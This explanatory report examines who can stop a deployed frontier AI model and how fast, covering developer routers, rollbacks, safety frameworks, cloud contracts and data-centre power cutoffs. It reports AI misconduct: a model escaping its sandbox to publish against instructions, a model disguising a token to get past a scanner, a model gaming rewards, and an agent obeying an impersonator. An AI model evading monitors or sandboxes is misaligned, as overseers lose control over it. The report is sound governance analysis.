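# Who can stop a deployed frontier AI model, and how quickly

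## What it means to stop a deployed model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those sold by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. People use these models to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks. A developer trains a model and then deploys it, which means making it available to customers. Stopping a deployed model means ending or limiting its use. How far anyone can do this depends on the model's physical form and on who controls the machines that run it.

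### Weights, inference and instances

Training produces a file of numbers, the weights, which determine how the model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released models, points out that once a developer publishes the weights, people can copy and redistribute them indefinitely. The weights do nothing until someone loads them into the memory of suitable chips and runs text through them, a step engineers call inference. An instance is a running copy of the model or a running session of work on it.

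One server can handle many sessions at once. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) measured how many coding agents a given system could serve before its responses became too slow. (An agent is a model connected to tools and credentials so that it can act over many steps.) Sessions in that test ran to as many as 200 turns, and each request averaged about 27,000 tokens, or word fragments, mostly tool output and history from earlier turns. Each request therefore includes the record of what the agent has been doing. If someone switches off the server, the sessions on it fail, but another server with the same weights can continue the work as soon as the agent's software tries again.

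The copies also run on different hardware in different companies' data centers, so a change to the model has to be made on several fleets of machines, which don't all change on the same day. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as saying that each needs its own optimizations. In August 2025 an error sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic finished rolling out the fix on Google's cloud on September 16 and on Amazon's on September 18, according to FAUN.dev. A shutdown need not take as long, because refusing requests is simpler than shipping corrected software.

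"There's no single plug to pull," according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, and the fleets of agents are growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold in a year as of November 2026, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. The 4.6-fold figure measures growth in how many agents the chips could run, and the number actually running may be lower.

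### Where the copies run

Models reach their users in a handful of deployment forms.

| Deployment form | Who runs the model | Who can switch a copy off directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the developer | The developer, on its own or rented machines | The developer |
| Hosted by a cloud partner | A cloud company, by agreement with the developer | The cloud company, and the developer as far as the agreement allows |
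| Self-hosted under licence | The customer, on machines it controls | The customer |
| Open-weight | Anyone who has downloaded the weights | Whoever runs that copy |
| Agentic | Any of the above, with a separate program acting on the model's output | Whoever runs the model, and whoever operates the agent |

With a hosted model, every request passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls, and either can refuse it. Such partnerships are common. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry, according to MPT Solutions' *Renting Compute From Three Clouds Is the Default Now*. On Bedrock, according to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic is the seller and its terms govern the use of the model, while Amazon supplies the machines and sends the invoice.

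Some arrangements fall between hosting and self-hosting. Slack, the workplace messaging company, ran another firm's closed model in a cloud environment that kept Slack's data hidden from the provider and the model's weights hidden from Slack. Slack's own engineers still deployed the software across several Amazon regions, balanced the traffic and managed capacity. Such a customer can switch off its copies of the model but cannot move them elsewhere.

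Open-weight models are the hardest to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that nobody can roll back all the existing copies once the weights are available for download. The host of a closed model can push a fix to every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish one and rely on people to install it.

An agent can be built on any of these. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, distinguishes the model from the program that runs it. When a model is asked to send an email, it produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the message. That program is ordinary software and needs credentials, the keys and passwords that let it use other services. Cancelling a credential therefore blocks the actions that depend on it, whatever the model produces. A persistent agent keeps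 running, or restarts itself on a schedule or in response to an event, without a person prompting it, so it doesn't stop when its user logs off.

How much control exists in practice varies with the form. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. These ratings describe major commercial providers and come from one researcher; a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. The paper finds none of the twenty adequate against a high-capability state that runs the model itself.

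### Five things people call stopping

Stopping a deployed model can mean actions of very different scope. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of options for developers, from capping use to destroying the model.

Throttling is the mildest option. A developer can cap the number of prompts, the calls a model makes to other software, the number of users or the number of applications built on the model. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit, and agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become usable. When people misuse those agents, the company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. An agent needs many calls, so a cap can make it unusable even though the model still runs. A patient user, however, can get the same outputs more slowly.

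Cutting off one user leaves the model running for everybody else, but identifying that user can be difficult. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but has more trouble identifying people who reach the model through somebody else's application. Ansari's list of adversaries also includes a person who spreads requests over many false accounts.

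Withdrawing a model from everyone ends the hosted service, and may have to include earlier versions if they share the fault. The weights stay on the developer's storage, so the model can be restarted. Downloaded copies and copies on customers' own machines keep running, and O'Brien and colleagues say their measures are largely unenforceable for open-source models. An agent may also keep running if its operator has set it up to switch to a different model when its own is withdrawn. Exceptions also weaken a withdrawal. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. Cutting power to the machines is a cruder way to end the service, and shuts down everything else running on them.

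An operator can also halt the agents that use a model without stopping the model itself. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch. Axios reports that it can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and that it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Other customers of the same model are unaffected. According to Perez, someone must still close each scheduled task and each instruction already sent. Halting an agent also does not undo actions it has completed, such as making a sale or deleting a file.

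Deleting the weights is the only one of these measures that can be permanent, but only if it reaches every copy, and a party can delete only the copies it holds. An instance that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep running after the stored file is deleted, so the operator has to shut down running instances as well. Deletion prevents a later restart or theft from that storage. It also destroys what an investigator would most want to examine, which is a good reason to withdraw a model first and decide about deletion later.

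### Stop time

A company may say that it can switch off a model in seconds. That usually describes one step out of five:

Stop time = detection + decision + order + execution + verification

Detection runs from the first sign of trouble until someone able to respond knows about it. That person, or a committee, then has to decide what to do. The order must then reach whoever holds the controls. This takes no time if the decision-maker holds them, but may take a long time if a government must instruct a developer and the developer must instruct a cloud company. Execution is switching the model off. Verification means checking that the activity has ended, which requires knowing what was running. OpenAI, for example, took four days to trace a July 2026 intrusion to its own agents.

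Companies can set time limits in advance for some of these steps. Axios reports that under OpenAI's revised procedure, staff who receive an alert about an agent must pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This limits how long the decision can take, but only when the monitoring system detects the problem.

Perez describes an accident that shows how little the switch itself may matter. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that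 the campaign worked, but the machinery was the same, and nearly all the difference in response time came from how quickly people noticed the problem and decided to act.

In two older AI cases, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it invented facts. These figures appear to count from launch, so the actual stop times were probably shorter. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that these cases are much of a guide to future withdrawals, since neither model had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. A company is likely to hesitate longer when a withdrawal would hurt more customers.

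### Coverage

Coverage is the share of running instances that a stop reaches. For a model that runs only on its developer's machines, coverage can approach 100%, and the developer can count the instances to check. For an open-weight model, nobody knows the total number of instances, so a developer may halt every one it can see without knowing whether that was most of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the spread and use of such models as difficult to track, and adds that they pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across borders.

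A fast stop that misses some instances can eventually allow more running than a slow stop that reaches them all. Suppose 10,000 instances of a model are running. One stop takes ten minutes and reaches 60% of them; another takes three days and reaches them all. After three days, the fast stop has allowed about 289,000 instance-hours of further running and the slow one 720,000. The slow stop's total then stays fixed, but the fast stop has left 4,000 instances running, so its total passes 720,000 after about seven and a half days and keeps rising.

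Whether a slow, complete stop is worse than a fast, partial one depends on the harm. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off its owner's investments. It can finish before the owner has read the confirmations, and a complete stop three days later recovers nothing. In a long campaign of fraud or hacking, the instances that survive a fast, partial stop can continue the work, and the surviving 40% may well include the copies it was most important to stop. People who expect to lose access also have a strong reason to keep a copy that the developer can't reach, however quickly it acts. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that preventing the use of powerful weights becomes very challenging once malicious actors or the public have them.

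### Ability and authority

The ability to stop a model and the right to order a stop often belong to different parties. A cloud company may be technically able to cut off a customer without having the contractual right to do it, and a government may have the right but no access to the controls. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two Claude models. Only Anthropic could carry out the order, and it withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality.

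Older industries divided these powers deliberately. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also divide them. A supporter quoted by Computer Weekly says the largest developers would have to maintain the technical ability to contain or shut down their most powerful systems, while the government would gain emergency authority to order a shutdown.

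The ability to stop a system causes problems if nothing checks whether the person ordering the stop is authorized to do so. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

Perez also tried to find out whether legal authority or technical capacity is more often missing. He had two language models code some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms such as deepfakes and fraud. Someone had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. For physical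 harms and for agents, what was missing was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. The database covers only incidents that people reported, and the cases include vehicles and robots as well as language models, so the proportions may not carry over to frontier models. If the pattern does hold for agents, a new law that only gives someone the power to order a stop would leave most of the problem unsolved.

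## How a developer switches off a model it serves

A request to a hosted model passes through several pieces of the developer's software before any text comes back, and the developer can block it at any of them. Where the developer blocks requests determines who loses access and what happens to work in progress.

### The path of a request

A customer's program sends the text to be processed, a credential that identifies the account, and the name of a model. The developer's gateway, the software that receives requests, checks that the credential is valid and the account has not used up its allowance. A router then looks up the model's name and picks a server with that model's weights loaded. Some names refer to one fixed version of a model, while others are aliases for whichever version the developer currently prefers. The server generates the reply a fragment at a time and usually sends each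 fragment as it appears. Filters may check both the customer's text and the reply.

| Where the developer acts | Replies in progress | What the customer's software receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway: suspend the account or cancel its credential | Usually run to the end | An error on the next request |
| Router: remove the model's name | Usually run to the end | An error on the next request, for every customer using that name |
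| Router: point the name at another model | Usually run to the end on the old model | A normal reply from the other model |
| Servers: shut down machines running the model | Break off partway | A dropped connection, then a reply from another server if one is still up |
| Filter: block certain content | Break off or never start | A refusal or a partial reply |

The gateway checks each request once, so cancelling a credential rarely interrupts a reply. But an agent sends a new request at every turn, so its session ends at the next request. If the developer suspends an agent's account just after the agent starts a twenty-minute software test, the test runs to the end, but the gateway rejects the results when the agent's program sends them to the model. As Perez notes, actions already begun also continue when the developer shuts down the model's servers.

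Redirecting a model's name to a different model disrupts customers least, because their programs keep working and they may not notice the change. Developers can roll back a faulty update this way. Redirecting doesn't affect a program that requests a fixed version by name. When the developer removes that version, the program fails until someone edits it, unless its programmer set a fallback in advance.

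Shutting down some of the servers only moves their sessions to others that have the model loaded. To stop the model completely, a developer therefore has to remove its name and then shut down the servers to end the replies still in progress.

Filters can act in the middle of a reply. Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 plan to use classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognize dangerous content. They would update their score as each fragment of a reply appeared. Slower, more thorough checks would run on finished conversations. These checks can't take back a reply, but they can lead the company to suspend an account or patch a jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards.

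### Measures short of withdrawal

O'Brien and colleagues sorted a developer's options into five groups in 2023, when few businesses depended on these models. User restrictions block particular people or groups, or limit access to an approved list. Frequency limits cap use, as described earlier. Feature restrictions make the model less capable. The developer can reduce how much text the model takes into account at once, reset sessions after a set number of prompts, filter its output, or stop customers from training it further. Use restrictions forbid high-stakes applications or cut the model off from tools such as a web browser. The last group, shutdown, includes taking the model off the market, disconnecting its power, destroying the model, and barring its return until independent reviewers approve.

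Some of these restrictions are much easier to enforce than others. A developer can apply a frequency limit at the gateway without knowing anything about the customer's business. To enforce a ban on high-stakes applications, it has to find out what the customer is doing with the model. O'Brien and colleagues say this requires identity checks like those banks perform.

The measures can also be combined. In one of their examples, a developer finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Managers call an emergency meeting and restrict the model to safety-critical customers, and everyone else gets the previous generation until engineers have fixed the problem. The gateway checks customers against an approved list, and the router redirects the model's name to the older model for everyone else. The switch is quick only if the older model is still available and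 has enough machines to take the extra traffic.

Much of the paper is about preparing for such a switch. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree in advance with critical customers on what will replace the model, whether that is an earlier version, ordinary software or human staff, and to put this in the contract. They also want developers to write down who may order each measure. They suggest automatic triggers for cases where harm would occur before people could meet to decide. For other cases, they point to Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on the production line pause the line.

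Developers have since adopted many of the narrower measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping classifiers on its models that are at least as robust as its first generation, with exemptions for vetted users. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions safeguards including identity checks on users, action against accounts, and finding and patching jailbreaks. According to Perez, in June 2026 Anthropic offered the public Claude Fable 5, which was the same model as its restricted Claude Mythos 5 but with classifiers that sent requests touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. This in effect switched off part of the model for most people, while a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers used a version with some of those safeguards lifted.

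A filter annoys a few of the developer's customers. A shutdown can break customers' applications and lead those customers to switch to a competitor, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause deaths. This difference in consequences probably explains much of why the narrow measures spread first.

### How long rollbacks have taken

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model took place in April 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI, staff had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took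 about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

About four days passed between the release and the completed rollback, and the rollback itself took one of them. OpenAI was well placed to act because it controlled the service, had a working older version to return to, and faced no dispute about whose decision it was. Refusing all requests would have been faster, but it would have left ChatGPT's users without a working service. Even a planned removal can provoke a backlash from users, as OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o did that August.

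xAI's case in July 2025 was different because the company stopped one outlet for a model. Its chatbot Grok answers posts on the social network X, and after a software change it began to produce antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI suspended the replies on July 8. The company later put the time that the faulty code was live at 16 hours, and traced the fault to code that fed the bot on X, separate from the underlying language model. It could therefore silence the bot without withdrawing the model. If the fault had been in the weights, stopping the replies on X would have left every other user exposed to it.

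OpenAI's next well-described stop involved a model that was not available to the public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave some staff access to the model and monitored what it did. The model misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. In one case, a scanner blocked it from using a login token to reach other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, reassembled them while its program ran, and stated that it did this to get past the scanner.

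After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, retrained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of the model's actions. Then it restored access for limited use. Redeployment had begun several weeks before the July post, but OpenAI did not say when it paused access or how long it took to decide on the pause or carry it out. The case shows that a developer will pause a valuable model on its own initiative, at least when no paying customer is affected.

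In another incident before the pause, OpenAI had asked the model to improve its result in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its findings only on Slack. The contest's instructions called for posting on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted its findings on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 submitted during an outside company's test. The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not retract the method.

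OpenAI's new monitor can pause a single session instead of the model for everyone. It alerts the user, who reviews what happened and may let the work continue. Leaving this choice to the user works only if they review the session carefully. This pause is separate from the company's 30-minute rule for staff who receive an alert about an agent. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It did not publish the catch rate.

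In August 2026 OpenAI again limited a model before release. According to Perez, the company could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the level of hacking ability it classes as Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, while development continued. Later that month OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Perez notes that Anthropic had rolled back part of a model's training in February, after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and had frozen some of its training environments in April, but disclosed neither until the end of August. Pausing a model in the laboratory is far easier than withdrawing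 one that businesses rely on, so these cases are weak evidence of how quickly a developer would withdraw a deployed model.

### What developers have promised

Developers publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Perez examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and concluded that they cover delaying or withholding a model, but not halting one already in use. The current texts largely support his conclusion, but the history of Anthropic's policy complicates it.

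In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic promised to withdraw a model if it turned out to need stronger safeguards, the company could not put them in place at once, and temporary measures such as blocking some replies did not reduce the risk enough. Anthropic would then "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one until the safeguards were ready. It expected to do this rarely. It also promised to write procedures for emergencies, including restricting access to a deployed model, and to run exercises to make sure they worked.

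Neither promise appears in version 3.4, which has been in force since July 8, 2026, and is based on a complete rewrite from that February. Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment of its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all of them have effective safety measures. Otherwise it would "strongly consider pausing" if that would make its models safer. Anthropic loosened its commitments on the grounds that a developer that stops alone may leave the field to less careful ones. That is a serious argument about training new models, but it is weaker for a deployed model with a dangerous fault, because withdrawing the model removes that danger whatever competitors do, unless their models are just as dangerous.

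Perez's account leaves out one part of the current policy that applies to models in use. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and explain whether their benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the decision. This gives the company a regular occasion to withdraw a model, but no rule about when it must, and a review every few months cannot replace an emergency procedure. Anthropic may still run the exercises it described in 2025, but it no longer promises to.

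Google DeepMind requires an internal body to approve the remaining risk before it releases a model. After release, the company may revise its risk assessment and safeguards in response to incidents, but its framework does not require it to withdraw the model if the new assessment is bad. If a model reaches one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google DeepMind aims to share information with the government where that would help, but it does not commit to taking the model offline.

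Perez found that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. That commitment does not cover copies already in use by customers. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, response teams investigate incidents and act to "mitigate and contain" them, which could include withdrawing a model but does not have to. When OpenAI approves a model, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Recording these conditions is a sensible start on a trigger for withdrawal, but the provisions on risk and incidents don't commit the company to withdraw the model when the conditions arise.

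OpenAI's public statements go further. Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI would slow or stop developing or deploying systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and that its preparedness framework required this. Perez reads the framework as requiring a halt only to development. Stopping deployment could also mean only that OpenAI would not release its next model. eWeek reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, which could settle both questions.

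The nearest thing to a commitment to halt is in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which a developer can use to show that it complies with the law. Perez quotes a measure in the code under which signatories will withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks are not acceptable. OpenAI describes its governance framework as the public summary of the safety framework that the code calls for. Perez is therefore right about the companies' frameworks taken alone, but signatories have also made a commitment that can apply to a deployed model. Its weakness is that the developer itself judges whether the risks are acceptable.

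Perez's sample is also small. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve developers with published frameworks. For Microsoft, Perez used a general responsible AI standard from 2022, which calls for product teams to describe how they would roll back a system or turn off a feature, and how long either would take to reach every place where it runs. That time estimate would be useful for any frontier model. The standard treats discontinuing an unfit system as one option among several. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) addresses the problem more specifically, listing a model that people can no longer reliably shut down among the dangers the company tests for. Perez did not examine that document or xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), so his finding can't be extended to either company's current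 commitments.

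## What cloud providers, data centres and power companies can cut off

Developers rent many of the machines that run their models from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company can therefore stop a model without the developer's help, and a power company can do so by cutting electricity to a whole building. But these companies control accounts, servers and electrical circuits, which seldom correspond to a single model. Cutting them off usually stops a lot of other work too, and may still miss copies of the model running elsewhere.

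### Models, accounts and machines

A cloud company that sells models through a catalogue can remove one of them, as Amazon did with two Claude models in June 2026. Requests for that model then fail, as they do when a developer removes a model's name from its own router. The company can also suspend a customer's account, which blocks everything the customer does there, including work unrelated to AI. If a customer runs a model itself on rented servers, the company can shut the servers down.

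Contracts determine how much notice a company has to give before cutting off service. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes a standard customer agreement, last updated on June 1, 2026.

| What AWS may do | Notice it must give |
|---|---|
| Discontinue a service, or a material part of one, that the customer uses | 12 months, with exceptions |
| End the agreement without giving a reason | 30 days |
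| Suspend an account or one of its users | Immediate effect once it tells the customer |
| End the agreement to comply with the law or a government's request | Immediate effect once it tells the customer |

AWS can suspend an account if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or to anyone else, could expose AWS to liability, or seriously breaches the customer's agreement with AWS. The agreement excludes liability for downtime, so AWS would owe little under the contract for a mistaken suspension, although it might lose the customer. AWS can also end the agreement at a government's request, even if no law requires it to, so a cutoff could be politically motivated.

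The 12-month rule has wide exceptions that could let AWS remove a dangerous model quickly. AWS owes customers only as much notice as is reasonably practicable if it is responding to an emergency, a risk of harm to itself or its services, an intellectual property dispute, or a legal requirement. The 2021 version of Google Cloud's terms also promised 12 months' notice, unless Google replaced the service with a materially similar one. Neither clause mentions individual models. A customer could argue that losing a particular model means losing a material part of the service, and Google could reply that a newer model is a similar replacement. Developers that rent chips on a very large scale probably negotiate their own terms, so a cloud company may have less freedom to cut off Anthropic than to cut off one of Anthropic's customers.

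Where a model runs determines who holds its weights. A cloud company that serves a model on its own machines has a working copy, even if the developer owns the model and the contract forbids the cloud company's staff to open the file. AI21 Labs and Anthropic are the legal sellers of their models on Amazon's Bedrock, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. These developers can stop selling a model, but where Amazon's machines serve it, Amazon has to shut it down.

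A cloud company's catalogue can also list a model that runs on the developer's machines. The cloud company can then remove the listing but has no copy of the model to switch off. A listing on Google's cloud or Microsoft's Foundry is not enough to establish whose machines run the model. The private contract between the two companies presumably governs the right to delete any stored weights.

### What a provider can see

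A cloud company knows which model a customer has picked from its catalogue, but it may know much less about how the customer uses it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a security design called zero operator access, intended to keep AWS staff out of customers' data. Automated tools may look for misuse, and AWS stores the inputs and outputs of certain models for this purpose.

On rented servers, the provider often doesn't know which model is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) used interviews and the privacy policies of large and small companies to examine what information providers collect. Providers have billing records of which chips a customer rents and for how long, which are hard for customers to falsify. Providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines. A provider can probably use this data to distinguish a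 large training run from a model in service, and to estimate how much computation each uses. It typically can't inspect the customer's code or data, and AWS promises in its customer agreement not to do so except to run its services or comply with the law.

Two models of similar size could look much the same to a cloud provider that does not inspect its customers' code or data. Customers can also disguise a workload, though this usually reduces performance, and the chips used for AI also run graphics and scientific computing. Heim and colleagues concluded that cutting off an account is highly feasible and already common, but that a provider cannot cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If thieves were running a stolen model on rented servers, the provider would need someone to tell it which accounts to suspend. Otherwise it would have to break its promise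 of confidentiality or suspend many innocent customers whose machines showed the same patterns.

The paper suggests getting around this with confidential computing, which runs software in a sealed part of the chip that the machine's owner can't read. With further development, it might let customers prove which model they are running without revealing anything else. Without such a proof, confidential computing would leave the provider knowing even less than it does now.

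Heim and colleagues also want providers to verify who their largest customers are. In risky cases, a provider could investigate who ultimately owns the company renting the chips. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers, and the paper recommended extending them to Americans who use computing power on the scale of a frontier developer. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the paper used as its case study. SB 1047, a California bill from 2024, would have gone beyond identity checks by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models.

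Identity checks would sometimes speed up a stop, because an official who knew that a company was running a dangerous model could ask each provider whether that company was a customer. Common record-keeping would also make it harder for customers to avoid scrutiny by dividing their work among several providers. But the checks would not reveal which model was running, and they would apply mainly to customers who rent very large numbers of chips. Running a few copies of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so someone with a stolen copy might never rent enough chips to be checked.

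A provider that identifies the right customer has milder options than suspension. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could let the customer use fewer chips, slow the work down, or turn off only the workload of concern while regulators investigate.

### Cutting the power

Cutting a data center's electricity stops any software running there, however well the customer has hidden it. Texas has rules for cutting power to large data centers, although their purpose is to protect the power grid.

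The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, requires utilities to agree on a way to cut off new customers on the high-voltage network when the grid runs short of power. Utilities must install any equipment needed for this before connecting the customer. The requirement covers only customers connected after December 31, 2025, so it does not apply to data centers that were already running.

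Stricter conditions can apply when a data center opens beside an existing power plant and draws electricity directly from it. ERCOT's *Grid Reliability, Data Centers, and Net-Metering Arrangements* (2026) explains how ERCOT, which operates Texas's main grid, handles such sites. ERCOT first warns the data center that supplies may become tight. If they do, ERCOT instructs it to reduce its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes, while the plant sends its output to the grid. ERCOT later tells both to resume normal operations. State regulators approved two of these arrangements in April and May 2026. The larger data center uses up to 760 megawatts, which by ERCOT's rule of thumb would supply about 190,000 homes at peak hours.

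In July the regulators approved another, for a 260-megawatt AI data center that Crusoe planned with Google beside a wind farm. The data center must disconnect completely from the grid within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without compensation, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. ERCOT is to give at least an hour's warning when practicable. Crusoe objected that shutting down in 30 minutes could damage servers and lose data. The regulators answered that the company had accepted this risk in exchange for a faster connection. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) suggests the order could serve as a template for other large sites.

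Even a complete disconnection from the grid may not stop the machines. Under the Texas law, ERCOT can tell large customers with substantial backup generation to run their generators or reduce their use, and a customer that runs its generators can keep its servers on. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records a federal order, issued during an emergency in January 2026, that let ERCOT direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort to relieve the grid. An amended version, quoted by ERCOT (2026), explicitly included the facilities of hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Crusoe's wider site will also have 933 megawatts of gas turbines that are not connected to the grid. The power company doesn't control those turbines, so someone else would have to shut them down to stop the machines there.

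Switching off many data centers at once could destabilize the power grid. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, worries about data centers that drop off the grid during brief disturbances, because suddenly losing so much demand can upset the grid's frequency and voltage and cause other facilities to fail. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that under new rules the state could order data centers to disconnect if they can't ride out such disturbances. To avoid a sudden loss of demand, an emergency shutdown of AI across the state would have to be staggered, or data center operators would have to reduce their power use gradually before anyone opened the circuit breakers.

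These powers also depend on a problem with the grid, so S.B. 6 does not let ERCOT disconnect a data center for running a dangerous model. *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers* (Weber, 2026) reports that the state's energy agencies asked lawmakers for more authority in July 2026, but the debate was about electricity bills and reliability. S.B. 6 also provides for a service that pays large customers to reduce demand before an expected emergency, but the service must give them at least 24 hours' notice, which would be far too long to wait with a dangerous model.

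### Failover and regional outages

Cloud companies design their services to survive the loss of a data center. They group data centers into availability zones, and zones into regions. When one data center fails, others in its zone can take over the work, a process called failover. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune (2026) that this usually happens seamlessly, but that losing several data centers in a zone could leave too little capacity for all the work.

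Failover helps keep a service running for customers when a data centre closes, which makes it harder to stop a model by closing one. Moving the work to another region generally takes more preparation than failover within a zone, and a frontier model also needs enough suitable chips to be free there. If a developer sells a model through several cloud companies, its customers may also be able to switch to another company. Before cutting the power, an operator therefore has to disable failover or arrange for the other sites not to run the model.

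Drone strikes in March 2026 showed what happens when data centers shut down without any such planning. Drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fire crews cut the power to one of the Emirati sites while they put out the fire, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. On April 30 the company confirmed that the two damaged regions still could not support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly half a year.

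An October 2025 outage in Amazon's Northern Virginia region spread much further, though it involved no physical damage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a program that updates the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, two copies of the program interfered with each other and left the database's address record empty. Customers' software and many of Amazon's own systems could no longer find the database. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

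By then the failure had spread to the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. That system, which depended on the database, had lost contact with many of the servers and became overloaded as it tried to reconnect. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new work and restarted parts of the system, but launches of new servers did not fully return to normal until 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the outage began. Some customers' data-analysis systems remained unavailable until shortly after 4 a.m. the following day.

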